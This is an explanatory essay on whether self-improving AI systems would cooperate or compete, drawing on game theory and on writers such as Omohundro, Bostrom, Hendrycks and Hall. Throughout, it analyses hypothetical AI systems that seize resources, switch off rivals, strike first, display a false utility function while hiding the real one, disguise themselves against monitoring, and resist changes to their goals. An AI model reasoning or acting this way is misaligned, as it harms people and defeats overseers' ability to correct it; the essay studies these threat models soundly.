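# Would Self-Improving AI Systems Cooperate or Compete with Each Other?

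## The question and the ideas it rests on

A self-improving AI system is one that can change its own program or hardware, or build a successor, to reach its goals better. Much of the writing about such systems is about what a single one might do to people. A separate question is whether several of them would form alliances or become rivals if each cared about the others only as means or obstacles to its own goals. Writers on AI safety have argued about this since the 2000s. They take most of their tools from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

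The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) used chess-playing and theorem-proving machines among his examples in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose a system whose goal is to win chess games and another whose goal is to prove theorems run in the same data centre of a hundred computers. More computers would let the first search more positions and the second search more proofs, so either would do better with a hundred machines than with fifty. Neither system's goal includes helping or harming the other. The chess system could split the machines with the other system, trade with it (fewer machines by day for more at night, say), or try to take them all. Each option would be best for it in some circumstances.

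### Goals and utility

A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps achieve another goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of people filing tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims. The chess system's final goal is to win games. Getting computers is an instrumental goal, and so is anything it does about the theorem prover. Omohundro held that almost any final goal leads to a few instrumental goals, which he called drives, including getting more resources.

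In this literature, saying that a machine "wants" computers means only that it picks actions that tend to get them. Many game theorists use the word "agent" in the same limited sense. They mean the theory to cover bees and firms as well as people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains, so they make no claim about what goes on inside an agent.

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system prefers. Omohundro's example for a chess program is the total number of games it wins in a given future. When the system cannot be sure what an action will lead to, it can weight the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and add up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility:

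EU(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × U(o)

Here A is the action, o ranges over the possible outcomes, P is probability and U is utility. According to the standard theory of rational choice, an agent should take the action for which this sum is highest.

The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. Suppose the chess system has a 60% chance of winning a fight for all hundred machines and gets nothing if it loses. It assigns 10 to having all of them, 7 to having half and 0 to having none. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and an even split is worth 7, so it splits. If it assigned 5 to having half, fighting would still be worth 6 but a split would be worth only 5, so it would fight, even though it ranks the outcomes in the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows the same reversal with a walker facing a 60% chance of rain, who should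 take an umbrella under one set of utilities and leave it at home under another that ranks the outcomes identically. So knowing that two systems both want more computers isn't enough to predict whether they will fight. It also matters how much value the second fifty machines would add to the first fifty.

Omohundro argued that self-improvement pushes a system toward maximizing expected utility, whatever its original design, because behaving otherwise wastes resources. Most theory about how such systems would interact assumes something like this.

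### Cooperation without goodwill

Instrumental cooperation means working with another system only because doing so serves one's own goals. Instrumental competition means opposing, weakening or taking from another system for the same reason. The chess system that splits the machines because a fight looks too risky is cooperating instrumentally, and it would stop if its odds of winning improved enough.

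Omohundro's (2009) slides for *Creating a Cooperative Future* list three sources of cooperation: synergy, where both parties gain; the avoidance of what he called "dysergy", where both would lose; and compassion, where at least one party cares about the other. In one of his examples of synergy, cleaner fish get food and hammerhead sharks get clean skin, which explains their cooperation without assuming any affection between them. Compassion would have to be part of the utility function itself, as a higher value for outcomes in which the other party does well. Expected utility theory allows this, since it does not require preferences to be selfish. A system with such a utility function has a reason to help even when helping brings it nothing else. The argument about instrumental cooperation is about systems that lack this reason.

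Obedience to a common owner also looks like cooperation from outside. If one company runs both systems and has told them to take fifty machines each, an even split is evidence of how well they follow instructions, but it is little evidence of what they would do under different owners, or under none. One rough way to tell the cases apart is to remove the benefit or the instruction and see whether the systems keep sharing.

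### Zero-sum and positive-sum situations

In a zero-sum situation, such as chess, one side can gain only what the other loses. In a positive-sum situation, some outcomes are better for both sides than others, so the two sides have something to agree on.

Dividing the hundred computers is zero-sum in machines, because a machine that runs chess searches is not running proofs, but it usually isn't zero-sum in what the systems care about. A fight may wreck hardware, which gives both sides a reason to avoid it. Take the chess system that valued half the machines at 5, and suppose that a fight would destroy twenty of the hundred. If its utility is proportional to the number of machines, victory is worth 8 and fighting is worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, so it now prefers the split. Both systems may also gain from trade. If chess search needs fast processors and proof search needs large memories, each system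 can trade hardware it uses badly for hardware it uses well.

Most situations that interest economists mix cooperation and competition. Omohundro (2009), in *Coopetition in Biology Economics and AI*, applied the business term "co-opetition" to these situations, in which parties cooperate to create value and compete to divide it. Rival airlines compete for customers and landing slots, but they all benefit from spreading the cost of developing Boeing's planes. Even a gazelle and its predator, which have opposed interests in the gazelle's meat, both gain by avoiding a chase that would end without a catch. Parties can still fail to get a gain that they would share.

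### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard illustration of that failure is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the Rand Corporation in 1950. The name comes from a story about two arrested robbers, each of whom can confess or stay silent.

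Suppose the two AI systems each hold fifty machines and have agreed to leave each other's machines alone. A system cooperates if it keeps the agreement and defects if it breaks into the other's machines. In each pair below, the first number is the chess system's payoff and the second is the theorem prover's.

| | Theorem prover cooperates | Theorem prover defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Chess system cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
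| **Chess system defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the theorem prover keeps the agreement, the chess system gets 3 by keeping it too and 5 by breaking it. If the theorem prover breaks it, the chess system gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. The chess system gets more by breaking it in both cases. The same is true for the theorem prover, so both break the agreement and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it.

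This result is a Nash equilibrium (named after the mathematician John Nash), a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. The term does not imply that the result is good. Joint cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting.

Talking beforehand does not help the two systems, because a promise that nobody can enforce does not change the payoffs. Game theorists call such promises "cheap talk". Letting one side move first does not help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) quotes David Hume on two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Each would profit from the other's help with the harvest. But they have "no kindness" for each other, and the farmer who would have to help first expects no help in return once his neighbour's corn is in, so both work alone and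 lose their harvests.

Indifferent parties do not always face a Prisoner's Dilemma, which is not a typical game, according to the encyclopedia's article on game theory. Choosing which side of the road to drive on is also a game, but an agreement on a side nearly enforces itself, because nobody gains by driving on the left when everyone else drives on the right. This game has two equilibria, and the drivers' difficulty is settling on the same one. Whether two self-improving systems would be in a position more like the farmers' or the drivers' depends on more than the fact that they improve themselves.

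### When the game repeats

Two systems in one data centre would probably deal with each other more than once, which can change whether they cooperate. A system that expects to meet the other again has to consider what it will lose later by defecting now.

Suppose that after every round there is a probability p, which game theorists call "the shadow of the future", that another follows. Suppose also that each system plays a simple strategy: cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. Lasting cooperation gives each system 3 in every round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − p). A system that defects now gets 5 once and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + p/(1 − p). The first total is at least as large as the second when p is at least one half, so with these payoffs, even odds of another round are enough to make cooperation an equilibrium.

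Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not make it the predicted outcome, because permanent defection by both sides is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, as are a great many mixtures of cooperation and defection. There is also no single best way to play. Tit for Tat, a program that cooperates at first and then copies its opponent's last move, won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the early 1980s. In a near-replication by other researchers some twenty years later, it finished fourteenth out of fifty.

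Cooperation is harder to sustain when both players know which round is last. In that round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Both can foresee this, so they have nothing to gain by cooperating in the round before and defect there too, and so on back to the first. Yet people tend to cooperate until near the end. Theorists have explained this by supposing that players cannot reason through so many steps, do not care about very small gains, or suspect that the other may be playing Tit for Tat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is awkward for cooperation here to depend on deficiencies of knowledge or ability. Such explanations are harder to apply to self-improving systems, which would presumably try to repair their deficiencies. A system might still be unsure about the other player, though, and that is enough for some versions of the explanation.

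Finally, the calculation assumes that the injured party can still retaliate. If the chess system could take all hundred machines in one move and switch its neighbour off, there would be no later rounds in which the neighbour could punish it.

### What the answers turn on

That last difficulty is about relative power. Two systems have comparable power when each can seriously harm the other, or offer it something it cannot easily get alone. The threat of retaliation and the prospect of trade both depend on this. Unequal power is the harder case, and Omohundro's 2009 slides leave open whether two entities of different power can coexist at all, and whether cooperation would have to be built in.

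Much also depends on how far the goals conflict. The chess system and the theorem prover compete only for machines, so a larger data centre would reduce the conflict. If the chess system instead shared the data centre with a system whose final goal was for it to lose its games, adding hardware would not reduce the conflict.

A deal can also fail because of a commitment problem, in which one side will later have reason to break the deal and cannot bind itself now. Hume's farmers face this problem. Thomas Hobbes's remedy was a ruler who punishes anyone who breaks a promise, but two very capable AI systems might have nobody above them strong enough to do that. They might have other ways to bind themselves that people lack. Bostrom suggests that an agent could adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others verify that it had done so. Work on program equilibrium explores a related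 possibility, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's.

The evidence consists of informal arguments, mathematical models of bargaining and of programs that read each other's code, experiments with language-model agents (language models set up to take actions over many steps), and observation of systems in use. Most of the theory concerns systems more capable than any yet built. Bostrom, for example, writes mainly about a hypothetical agent whose instrumental reasoning far exceeds any human's. The experiments and observations concern present systems, so they bear on the theory only to the extent that there is reason to think their results would hold for much more capable systems.

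## The argument from what goal-seeking machines need

Omohundro developed his argument in papers and talks between 2007 and 2009. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, defined drives as tendencies that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. He was writing mainly about the danger that a single such system would pose to people. Applied to two systems, the argument has seven steps:

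1. A system with a goal picks the actions most likely to achieve it. Improving its own program makes every later action more effective, so a sufficiently advanced system will try to improve itself, whether or not its designers intended this.
2. A system that examines its own design will find inconsistencies that make it waste resources, and it will have a reason to remove them.
3. A system with no such inconsistencies acts as if it were maximizing expected utility.
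4. Everything a system does, from computing to building, uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do useful work). Having more of them helps with almost any goal.
5. These resources are limited, and a unit that one system is using is not available to another.
6. Unless a system's utility function gives some weight to others, harm to them does not count against an action, except where it makes trouble for the system itself.
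7. Two such systems with different final goals are therefore rivals for the same resources, even if neither is hostile to the other.

### Inconsistency and rivalry

Circular preferences are the simplest kind of inconsistency. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, described an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It would waste time and energy traveling in circles, and another agent could make money by selling it the tickets. If an agent's beliefs about probability are inconsistent, a bookmaker can similarly offer it bets that it accepts one by one but that together are certain to lose it money. According to the expected utility theorem, which dates to work by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, an agent free of all such weaknesses must act as if it were maximizing expected utility.

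Evolution removes these weaknesses only where something exploits them. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, described a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a competitor. It flew at the bumper for hours and returned every day for a month. Its ancestors had never encountered shiny bumpers, so evolution had not corrected the flaw. A self-improving system could look for its own flaws before anything exploited them. Omohundro therefore expected the economists' model of rational choice to describe such systems better than it describes people.

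Bostrom was less sure that a system would make its beliefs fully consistent. An agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that has a policy of not betting, loses little by holding some inconsistent beliefs, and removing them takes effort. Omohundro similarly thought that fully rational behaviour would take too much computation, and he described ways of approximating it. But a rival self-improving system is the kind of clever bookmaker that Bostrom's agent does not expect to meet. The pressure to be consistent should therefore be greater among several such systems than on one alone, at least for inconsistencies that the others could find.

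The case for competition depends more on the claims about resources. Omohundro traced competition to physics, because matter, energy, space and time can each serve many purposes but no portion can serve two at once. Omohundro (2013) added in *Rational agents have universal drives* that a system benefits from getting resources early, because it can use them for longer and keep others from using them. Self-protection gives systems another reason for conflict. A chess system can't win games while it is off, so another system that could switch it off is a danger to it, even if that system has shown no sign of trying.

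The seven steps do not specify how the systems would compete. Omohundro's 2013 list of ways to get resources from others ranges from trade to murder.

### Reasons to cooperate

People usually cite Omohundro for the drives, but in a March 2008 talk he also argued that entities face pressure to cooperate as well as compete, because those with somewhat aligned goals can often gain more than they lose by working together.

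Omohundro described synergy in more detail than his other two sources of cooperation, avoiding mutual loss and compassion. He divided it into economies of scale, complementary abilities and complementary needs. Birds in a flock benefit from economies of scale because they find food and spot predators better together than alone. The partners in a lichen have complementary abilities, with the fungus providing water and support while the algae photosynthesize. Cleaner fish and hammerheads have complementary needs.

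Self-improvement could erode all of these gains. A fungus cannot learn photosynthesis, but an AI system might build an ability it lacked and then have less need of a partner. Economies of scale come from running one large operation, which a single owner can also do. Complementary needs look more durable, because a system protects its final goals. But Bostrom points out that with mature technology, basic resources such as space and matter could serve almost any goal, so two very advanced systems might need much the same things even if their goals were very different. Trade can still benefit both sides when one is better at everything, provided they differ in what they do relatively well. But if the systems are indifferent to each other, each must also gain more from trading than from taking what the other has.

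Compassion is different, because Omohundro did not expect AI systems to be altruistic unless people built altruism into them from the start. If people did, self-improvement should preserve it, since a system that cared about others would resist becoming one that did not. A system that began by caring only about chess would likewise resist change.

There are exceptions, and some affect cooperation. Omohundro credited Carl Shulman with the observation that a system might add a desire for retribution to its utility function. Suppose the chess system threatens to retaliate if the theorem prover steals its machines. After a theft, the chess system would lose more machines by retaliating and recover none, so the theorem prover has no reason to believe the threat. The threat would be credible if the chess system had made itself value retaliation for its own sake and could show that it had. But Omohundro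 noted that the best strategy would be to display a vengeful utility function and hide the real one. He thought AI systems might prevent this deception by showing each other their source code. Actually valuing retribution is also dangerous, because a system that blamed the wrong neighbour for a theft would start a fight that benefited nobody.

A system that loses a war might also accept new goals. Omohundro suggested that it would rather have its utility function modified, keeping some of its original goals, than be destroyed. The winner would then gain a partner, though one that agreed under duress.

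Punishment by third parties could also encourage cooperation. In a talk in November 2007, Omohundro argued that even agents with no moral sense will behave properly in a society that reliably punishes them by more than they hope to gain. If a theft is worth 10 to a system and it faces a 50% chance of punishment, the penalty must exceed 20. He did not think that ordinary humans would be powerful enough to enforce such rules on AI systems, so other AI systems would have to do it. Those enforcers would then need some reason to cooperate with each other.

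### Mutually Assured Distraction

Two sides can gain by avoiding a mutual loss even if neither has anything the other lacks. Omohundro's most unusual idea is about such a loss.

Omohundro suggested that a superintelligent system with no rivals would build itself to be compact and to use energy efficiently. If two systems were in conflict, each would instead try to make its physical structure and behaviour so complex that the other had to waste resources sensing, representing and competing with it. The aim would be a shape that took others many resources to sense, store and predict, but took its owner few. He called the result "Mutually Assured Distraction", a play on nuclear "mutually assured destruction". Unlike a nuclear deterrent, which does most of its harm if it fails, distraction would use up resources on both sides for as long as it lasted, so both would have an incentive to replace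 it with what he called a "rational peace".

Suppose the chess system and the theorem prover each hold fifty machines, and each uses twenty to disguise itself and model the other, leaving thirty for its real work. If both stopped, and each used five machines to check on the other, each would have forty-five. But if only the chess system stopped, it would become easy to predict while its rival remained hard to predict, and it could lose everything. This is close to a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the waste gives both systems a reason to prefer peace but doesn't give either a reason to disarm first.

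Omohundro's measures for a rational peace include limited surveillance, shared infrastructure, a constitution, revealed source code and changes to utility functions. Several of these would require each system to become easier for the others to understand, but while the systems compete, each gains by becoming harder to understand. The hardest part may be moving from competition to peace.

Opponents sometimes spend resources to make themselves understood. When a cheetah appears, some gazelles leap four feet into the air instead of running away. The leap wastes energy and time, so a gazelle that does it could probably escape anyway, and the cheetah goes after the ones that run. Omohundro thought this kind of wasteful signal was relevant to situations that might arise among AI systems. But the leap demonstrates ability. A system trying to show that it would keep a peace agreement would need to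 give evidence of its intentions, and spare energy is poor evidence of those.

He also cited game theorist Robert Aumann's theorem that players with limited reasoning power can cooperate even in a Prisoner's Dilemma that they know will end. In his interpretation, signalling could use up the players' processing power. Such limits might persist even in self-improving systems if each system's rival kept it busy, because the limits would come from the rival's efforts and not from a defect that the system could fix.

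Disguise might not help the weaker of two unequal systems if the stronger could compute its way through it. To answer this concern, Omohundro relied on the claim that problems are easier to pose than to solve, which he tied to the assumption that P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly. If the classes differ, some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find.

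This would help a weak system. Suppose it encrypts its plans with a secret key, and the stronger system has no better method than trying every key. Each extra bit in the key doubles the work of the search but adds very little to the work of using the key. Thirty extra bits multiply the work of the search by about a billion, so a system with a billionth of its rival's computing power could make up the difference with little extra computation.

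But the argument needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which implies only that some cases of some problems become very hard as they grow. A system in hiding has to produce hard cases on demand and know their solutions. Cryptography relies on the same stronger assumption.

A more practical problem is that the stronger system may not have to solve anything. It can cut its neighbour's power cable without predicting its next move. Heat and power consumption are also hard to disguise, however complicated the system's inner workings. Secrecy protects a system best when the attacker wants something that is useless without the secret, and Omohundro proposed "energy encryption" as a way to make free energy useless in this sense.

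So there is fair reason to think that a weak system could keep secrets from a strong one, but much less to think that this would keep it safe. Omohundro claimed only that the asymmetry appeared to let "some range of weaker entities" coexist with stronger ones. The stronger side may also find the waste tolerable, and would then have little incentive to make peace.

### Instrumental convergence and other agents

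Bostrom restated the idea behind the drives as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom discussed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests that these goals act on a machine the way psychological drives act on people. Critics of the thesis mostly dispute what it assumes about goals.

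Bostrom's clearest case for unlimited acquisition is a "singleton", a superintelligent agent with no significant intelligent rivals, and so no one to cooperate or compete with. Such an agent could launch one self-copying probe and let its descendants spread through space. This would take so little effort that even slightly useful resources would be worth collecting. An agent that faces competitors of similar power may find that expansion is not worthwhile, for instance because the competitors already hold everything within reach. Bostrom also wrote that when a superintelligence is unsure whether other powerful ones exist, strategic considerations complicate the picture "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

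The thesis is also about ends. Bostrom thought we could predict that a superintelligence would pursue resources, but not what actions it would take to get them, since it might well find methods nobody had thought of. The thesis leaves open whether a superintelligence would get them by contract or by conquest.

Bostrom concluded that instrumental cooperation lasts only as long as it serves the agent's final goal. He imagined an agent whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi, and which behaves well toward humans because that gets more digits calculated. If it came to expect more digits from destroying them, its behaviour would change at once. He was writing about people, but the same reasoning applies to an alliance with another AI system. Bostrom also held that such an agent would in many situations have reason to eliminate potential threats "if possible", and another capable AI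 system might be a more serious threat than people are. This gives a system reason to strike first if it is confident of winning, and to be careful otherwise.

### Lessons from evolution

Omohundro also found cooperation among former competitors in the history of life. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry identified eight major transitions in evolution. In Omohundro's account, each joined separate entities into a cooperative whole that could do something better than its parts. Replicating molecules came to share compartments, single cells formed many-celled organisms, and solitary animals formed colonies. At every transition, he stressed, the parts still had an incentive to cheat. Cancer cells, for example, multiply more than is good for the organism. Every collective therefore had to develop a way to suppress cheats, such as the immune system in a body or the police and courts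 in a human society.

The eight transitions are less encouraging than they look, partly because they are all successes. Many other partnerships may have failed because of cheating and left no trace, so the transitions don't show how often cooperation succeeds. In some of them, the partners were also close relatives. The cells of a body carry nearly the same genes, so a cell that gives up its own reproduction still helps pass those genes on. Copies of one AI system might be in a similar position if they shared a goal, but the chess system and the theorem prover are not. A better parallel for them is the complex cell, whose organelles descend from organisms that once lived independently. Those partners were unrelated and still combined, but they lost the ability to live apart.

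Repeated favours, the mechanism Axelrod's tournaments made famous, seem to explain little of this. Omohundro reported in 2008 that biologists who looked for it had found only two examples: vampire bats that share blood with hungry neighbours, and ravens that share information about food.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety drew a much more pessimistic lesson from evolution. He argued that AI systems will vary, that companies will copy the designs that do well and drop the rest, and that natural selection will therefore shape AI systems whatever their designers intend. If one firm tells its system never to break the law and another tells its system only to avoid getting caught, the second system has more options, so it will generally do better and its design will spread. Evolution can also produce cooperation, as in ants, but Hendrycks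 argued that AI development lacks the conditions for it.

Hendrycks was concerned with how AI systems would treat people, so applying the argument to how they would treat each other takes a further step. Selection favours whatever gets a design copied. If systems that cooperate do better than those that act alone, selection could favour systems that cooperate with each other but treat everyone else badly. Ants, for example, cooperate very well within their colonies, and some colonies raid others.

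Neither lesson clearly applies to systems that redesign themselves on purpose. Selection can change a population's goals only if the goals vary and the variations persist. Hendrycks expected AI systems to drift from their intended nature as they built their successors, with the least constrained drifting furthest. Omohundro expected a system to guard its utility function, perhaps with multiple copies and error-correcting codes, because a changed goal would be a disaster by its present standards. If Omohundro is right, selection can do little to change goals within one line of successors, but it could still favor some lines over others. If ten developers release ten systems with different goals, the systems best at gaining resources will end up with more resources than the rest, even if every system keeps its original goal.

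Foresight also changes the lesson of the transitions. The immune system evolved without a plan, and cheats must have done a great deal of damage before it did. Two AI systems could agree on safeguards before pooling anything. But an AI system could also join an alliance intending to betray it, which a cancer cell cannot do. The biological record is good evidence that alliances need policing, but we can infer little from it about how often systems that can think ahead would manage to form them.

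### Systems trained as if they were alone

Omohundro and Bostrom reasoned about idealized agents, but a more recent objection starts from how developers build AI systems. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that the dominant methods treat the world as a fixed source of feedback. Developers train a model on stored text, adjust it using a frozen model of what people prefer, and score it on tests that do not react to it. Once the model is in use, it meets people, institutions and other AI systems that do react. Trivedi and colleagues use the term "solipsistic superintelligence" for what this approach would produce at its limit, a system extremely capable of solving tasks in a world that does not react to it.

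They imagine three competing reservation systems in San Francisco in 2027 that make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms adjust to demand that does not exist. The evening ends with empty tables in fully booked restaurants and hundreds of people unable to eat, although each system has done well by its own measure.

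The mathematical version compares a system's expected score on past data, J_train, with its expected score in use, J_deploy. Let θ stand for the system's adjustable settings and π_j for the behaviour of another agent j. The effect on J_deploy of a change in θ is then

dJ_deploy/dθ = ∂J_deploy/∂θ + Σ_j (∂J_deploy/∂π_j) × (dπ_j/dθ)

The first term on the right is the direct effect, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed. The sum is the total effect of the others' adaptations. If those adaptations hurt the system enough, the overall effect is negative even when the direct effect is positive, so a change that raises the score in training lowers it in use. Trivedi and colleagues call this property "self-undermining".

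The result assumes that the others' adaptations harm the system. That is reasonable for a system that relies on exploiting loopholes, because the others will close them. In trade, the other side's adaptation may well help the system. The derivation shows how capability can backfire, but not how often it would.

Trivedi and colleagues also use "cooperation" in a broader sense than instrumental cooperation, to mean the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones. They count it as a failure when pricing programs converge on prices above the competitive level. That outcome is a failure for customers, but between the programs it resembles instrumental cooperation. AI systems could therefore be uncooperative in the sense of the paper's title and still cooperate instrumentally with each other.

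Trivedi and colleagues argue that competition will weed out uncooperative systems only under certain conditions, including repeated dealings with identifiable partners, reputation, punishment, and enough time for these to work before the damage mounts up. AI systems often deal with each other anonymously or through intermediaries, and their owners can retrain them or hide behind shell companies.

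They also discuss a better reply, that a capable enough system could learn to predict how others will respond to it and plan accordingly. They doubt this for three reasons. Deploying a powerful new system creates situations with no precedent in its data. Others may change their behaviour because of its predictions. And a system that models a rival's model of itself faces an infinite regress, which it has to cut off at some point. They point out that financial markets still can't be forecast reliably over the long range, despite decades of improvements in modelling.

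These are good reasons to doubt that any system could foresee everything its arrival would set off, but cooperation does not require that much foresight. A system that cooperates until the other defects needs to know what the other just did and to believe that the game will probably continue. A self-improving system can also change after its makers release it, so it would have a reason to close the gap between training and use, as it would to fix any other harmful flaw. The limiting case that Trivedi and colleagues describe largely excludes this possibility, since that system can anticipate everything except the responses to its own deployment.

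Their objection is stronger against the idea that capability leads to cooperation. If two systems in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma each expect the other to defect in every round, defecting is the best choice for both, however capable they are.

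## What the arguments assume about relative power

Trivedi and colleagues doubt that capability leads to cooperation. But the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser, who wrote on machine ethics, had earlier argued that intelligent systems would cooperate because they would understand that cooperation benefits them. Critics replied that cooperation is beneficial only between parties of roughly comparable power.

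### Why cooperation might pay

In *Ethics for Machines*, Hall (2000) argued that human moral codes evolved because societies that followed them prospered. He expected AI systems to evolve consciences in the same way, but only after many societies of AIs had arisen and most had died out from fighting among themselves. But he thought a system at least as intelligent as a person could grasp the advantages of a conscience without this process.

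In a later lecture, Hall drew on a version of Axelrod's tournaments in which successful programs multiplied. In his reading of the results, the program that came to dominate a population was often just slightly nicer than the average. Its copies found each other, cooperated, and did better than the cheats around them. That made the population nicer on average, so a still nicer program could succeed next. Hall called this the "Moral Ladder". The steps have to come in order, because the nicest programs "get eaten alive" in a population of cheats. An AI system that understood this pattern could look for others that did too, and they could prove their good faith by publishing the code of their utility functions.

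In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, Hall also appeals to trade, using the economic idea of comparative advantage. He imagines a skilled worker who can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, and a neighbour, Joe, who can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day, the skilled worker makes 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys. They swap twelve widgets for the eight doohickeys. The skilled worker ends up with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe ends up with twelve widgets, which would have taken him twelve hours.

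Two of Hall's other reasons concern what a thief would gain or lose. He cites a World Bank survey in which natural resources made up 26% of wealth per person in poor countries but 2% in rich ones. About 80% of the wealth of rich countries was intangible, such as people's skills and the rule of law, which a conqueror cannot easily take. Hall also argues that an AI system has no fixed lifespan, so it has a long future to lose and cannot count on dying before it faces the consequences of its crimes.

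Waser made the more general claim that "ethics is actually an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior" (quoted in Benson-Tilsen and Soares 2016, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*). An attractor is a state that a system tends to move toward from many starting points. On this view, intelligent systems would become ethical whatever their initial goals, because cooperation and trade help with almost any goal. But Waser did not want designers to rely on this alone. His later paper, *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, considers giving machines moral emotions that they could not edit out.

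Most of these reasons assume that neither side can overpower the other. No program in Axelrod's tournaments could delete its opponent, and a long future doesn't restrain a system that can eliminate anyone who might punish it. The argument from intangible wealth is also weaker for AI systems than for countries, because an AI system's skills are in its program, and a thief that copies the program gets the skills too.

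Hall conceded that differences in ability might be much greater among AI systems than among people, that an early lead could help a system get more resources, and that this could remove the pressure to help one another. But he thought a sudden, decisive lead was unlikely. He expected about a decade to pass between the first general self-improving systems and systems significantly more capable than people, with no single group in control. One of his reasons was that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. That prediction now looks wrong, since programming was one of the first skilled jobs that AI systems learned to do well.

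### Fox and Shulman's reply

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010), Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman considered three ways intelligence might lead an AI system to be benevolent toward people: the system could find good behaviour useful, acquire a lasting disposition to behave well, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged each to be insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately brought it about.

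Fox also edited LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Benevolence* (2012), which sets out the part of the argument about power. People cooperate because they expect something in return, want a good reputation, or live in a society that punishes bad behaviour, and all of these reasons depend on what other people can do to them or for them. An AI much more intelligent than humans would not care about the rewards and punishments that humans could deliver, so benevolence would be useful to it only while the two sides had roughly equal power. *Benevolence* also says that a system that starts out cooperating for advantage could come to value cooperation for its own sake, as people sometimes do, but that this is unlikely for a sufficiently powerful system, which would resist a change to its goals.

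The writer Lincoln Cannon heard Fox present the argument and described it in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010). By his account, Fox said that instrumental benevolence comes from others' capacity to monitor, punish and reward, and used people's treatment of horses as an example of its limits. Cannon objected that the growing influence of the animal rights movement suggests a less bleak picture. But people in that movement mostly care about animals for the animals' own sake. Their success is compatible with Fox's argument, because it shows that compassion can protect the weak, not that self-interest can.

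Fox and Shulman were writing about people, but a weaker AI system would face the same difficulty with a stronger one. The weaker system might be better than people at monitoring, since it could read logs and network traffic at a computer's speed, but it would still need some way to act on what it saw. An article in Skeptic argues more generally that agents with ambitious goals will come into conflict over resources unless they care about each other or are close enough in capability to gain more from trade than from force.

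### The take-or-trade rule

The stronger side's choice comes down to a simple comparison. Let V be the value of what it could seize, C the cost of seizing it, and T the value of continued trade. It should take if

V − C > T

Suppose the chess system has become much stronger than the theorem prover. The theorem prover's machines and energy are worth 100 units to the chess system, which would lose 10 units in seizing them. Seizing them would yield a net 90 units and continued trade would yield 40, so the chess system seizes them. If only one of these numbers changed, it would choose trade only if it would lose more than 60 units in seizing them, if trade were worth more than 90, or if the machines and energy were worth less than 50. Punishment works by increasing the loss from seizing, and reward works by increasing the value of trade.

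In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) models the choice between trade and theft as a game. Humans own zinc, and a superintelligence that gives no weight to their welfare wants it for making paperclips. The AI moves first and either trades for the zinc or steals it. If it steals, the humans can accept the theft or punish the AI at some loss to themselves. They will punish it only if they lose less by doing so than by accepting the theft. The AI can work out in advance whether they would punish it, and it trades if they would.

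Thompson then supposes that humans cannot punish the AI and looks for other restraints. If several superintelligences compete for what humans produce, one that takes too much will drive people to its rivals. A patient superintelligence with no rivals would still have reason to leave people enough to go on producing. If it had no long-term stake in them, people could refuse to produce more than they needed to live on unless it paid in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

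A theorem prover could use the same tactics by moving to another owner's data centre or refusing to prove more theorems until the chess system paid. But these tactics work only if the stronger side needs the weaker side's labour. Hall's skilled worker saves half an hour a day by trading with Joe, enough to make four widgets. If the skilled worker were a program, it could run a copy of itself in Joe's workshop and make another 64. Comparative advantage makes trading with Joe better than ignoring him, but not necessarily better than replacing him.

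A similar doubt applies to *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law article that argues that giving AI systems legal rights would lead to peace because the gains from trade far exceed the gains from war. One reader asked whether sufficiently capable systems with property rights would soon own all the property. The article does consider whether such systems would have a long-term interest in trading with people, and its conclusion depends heavily on the answer.

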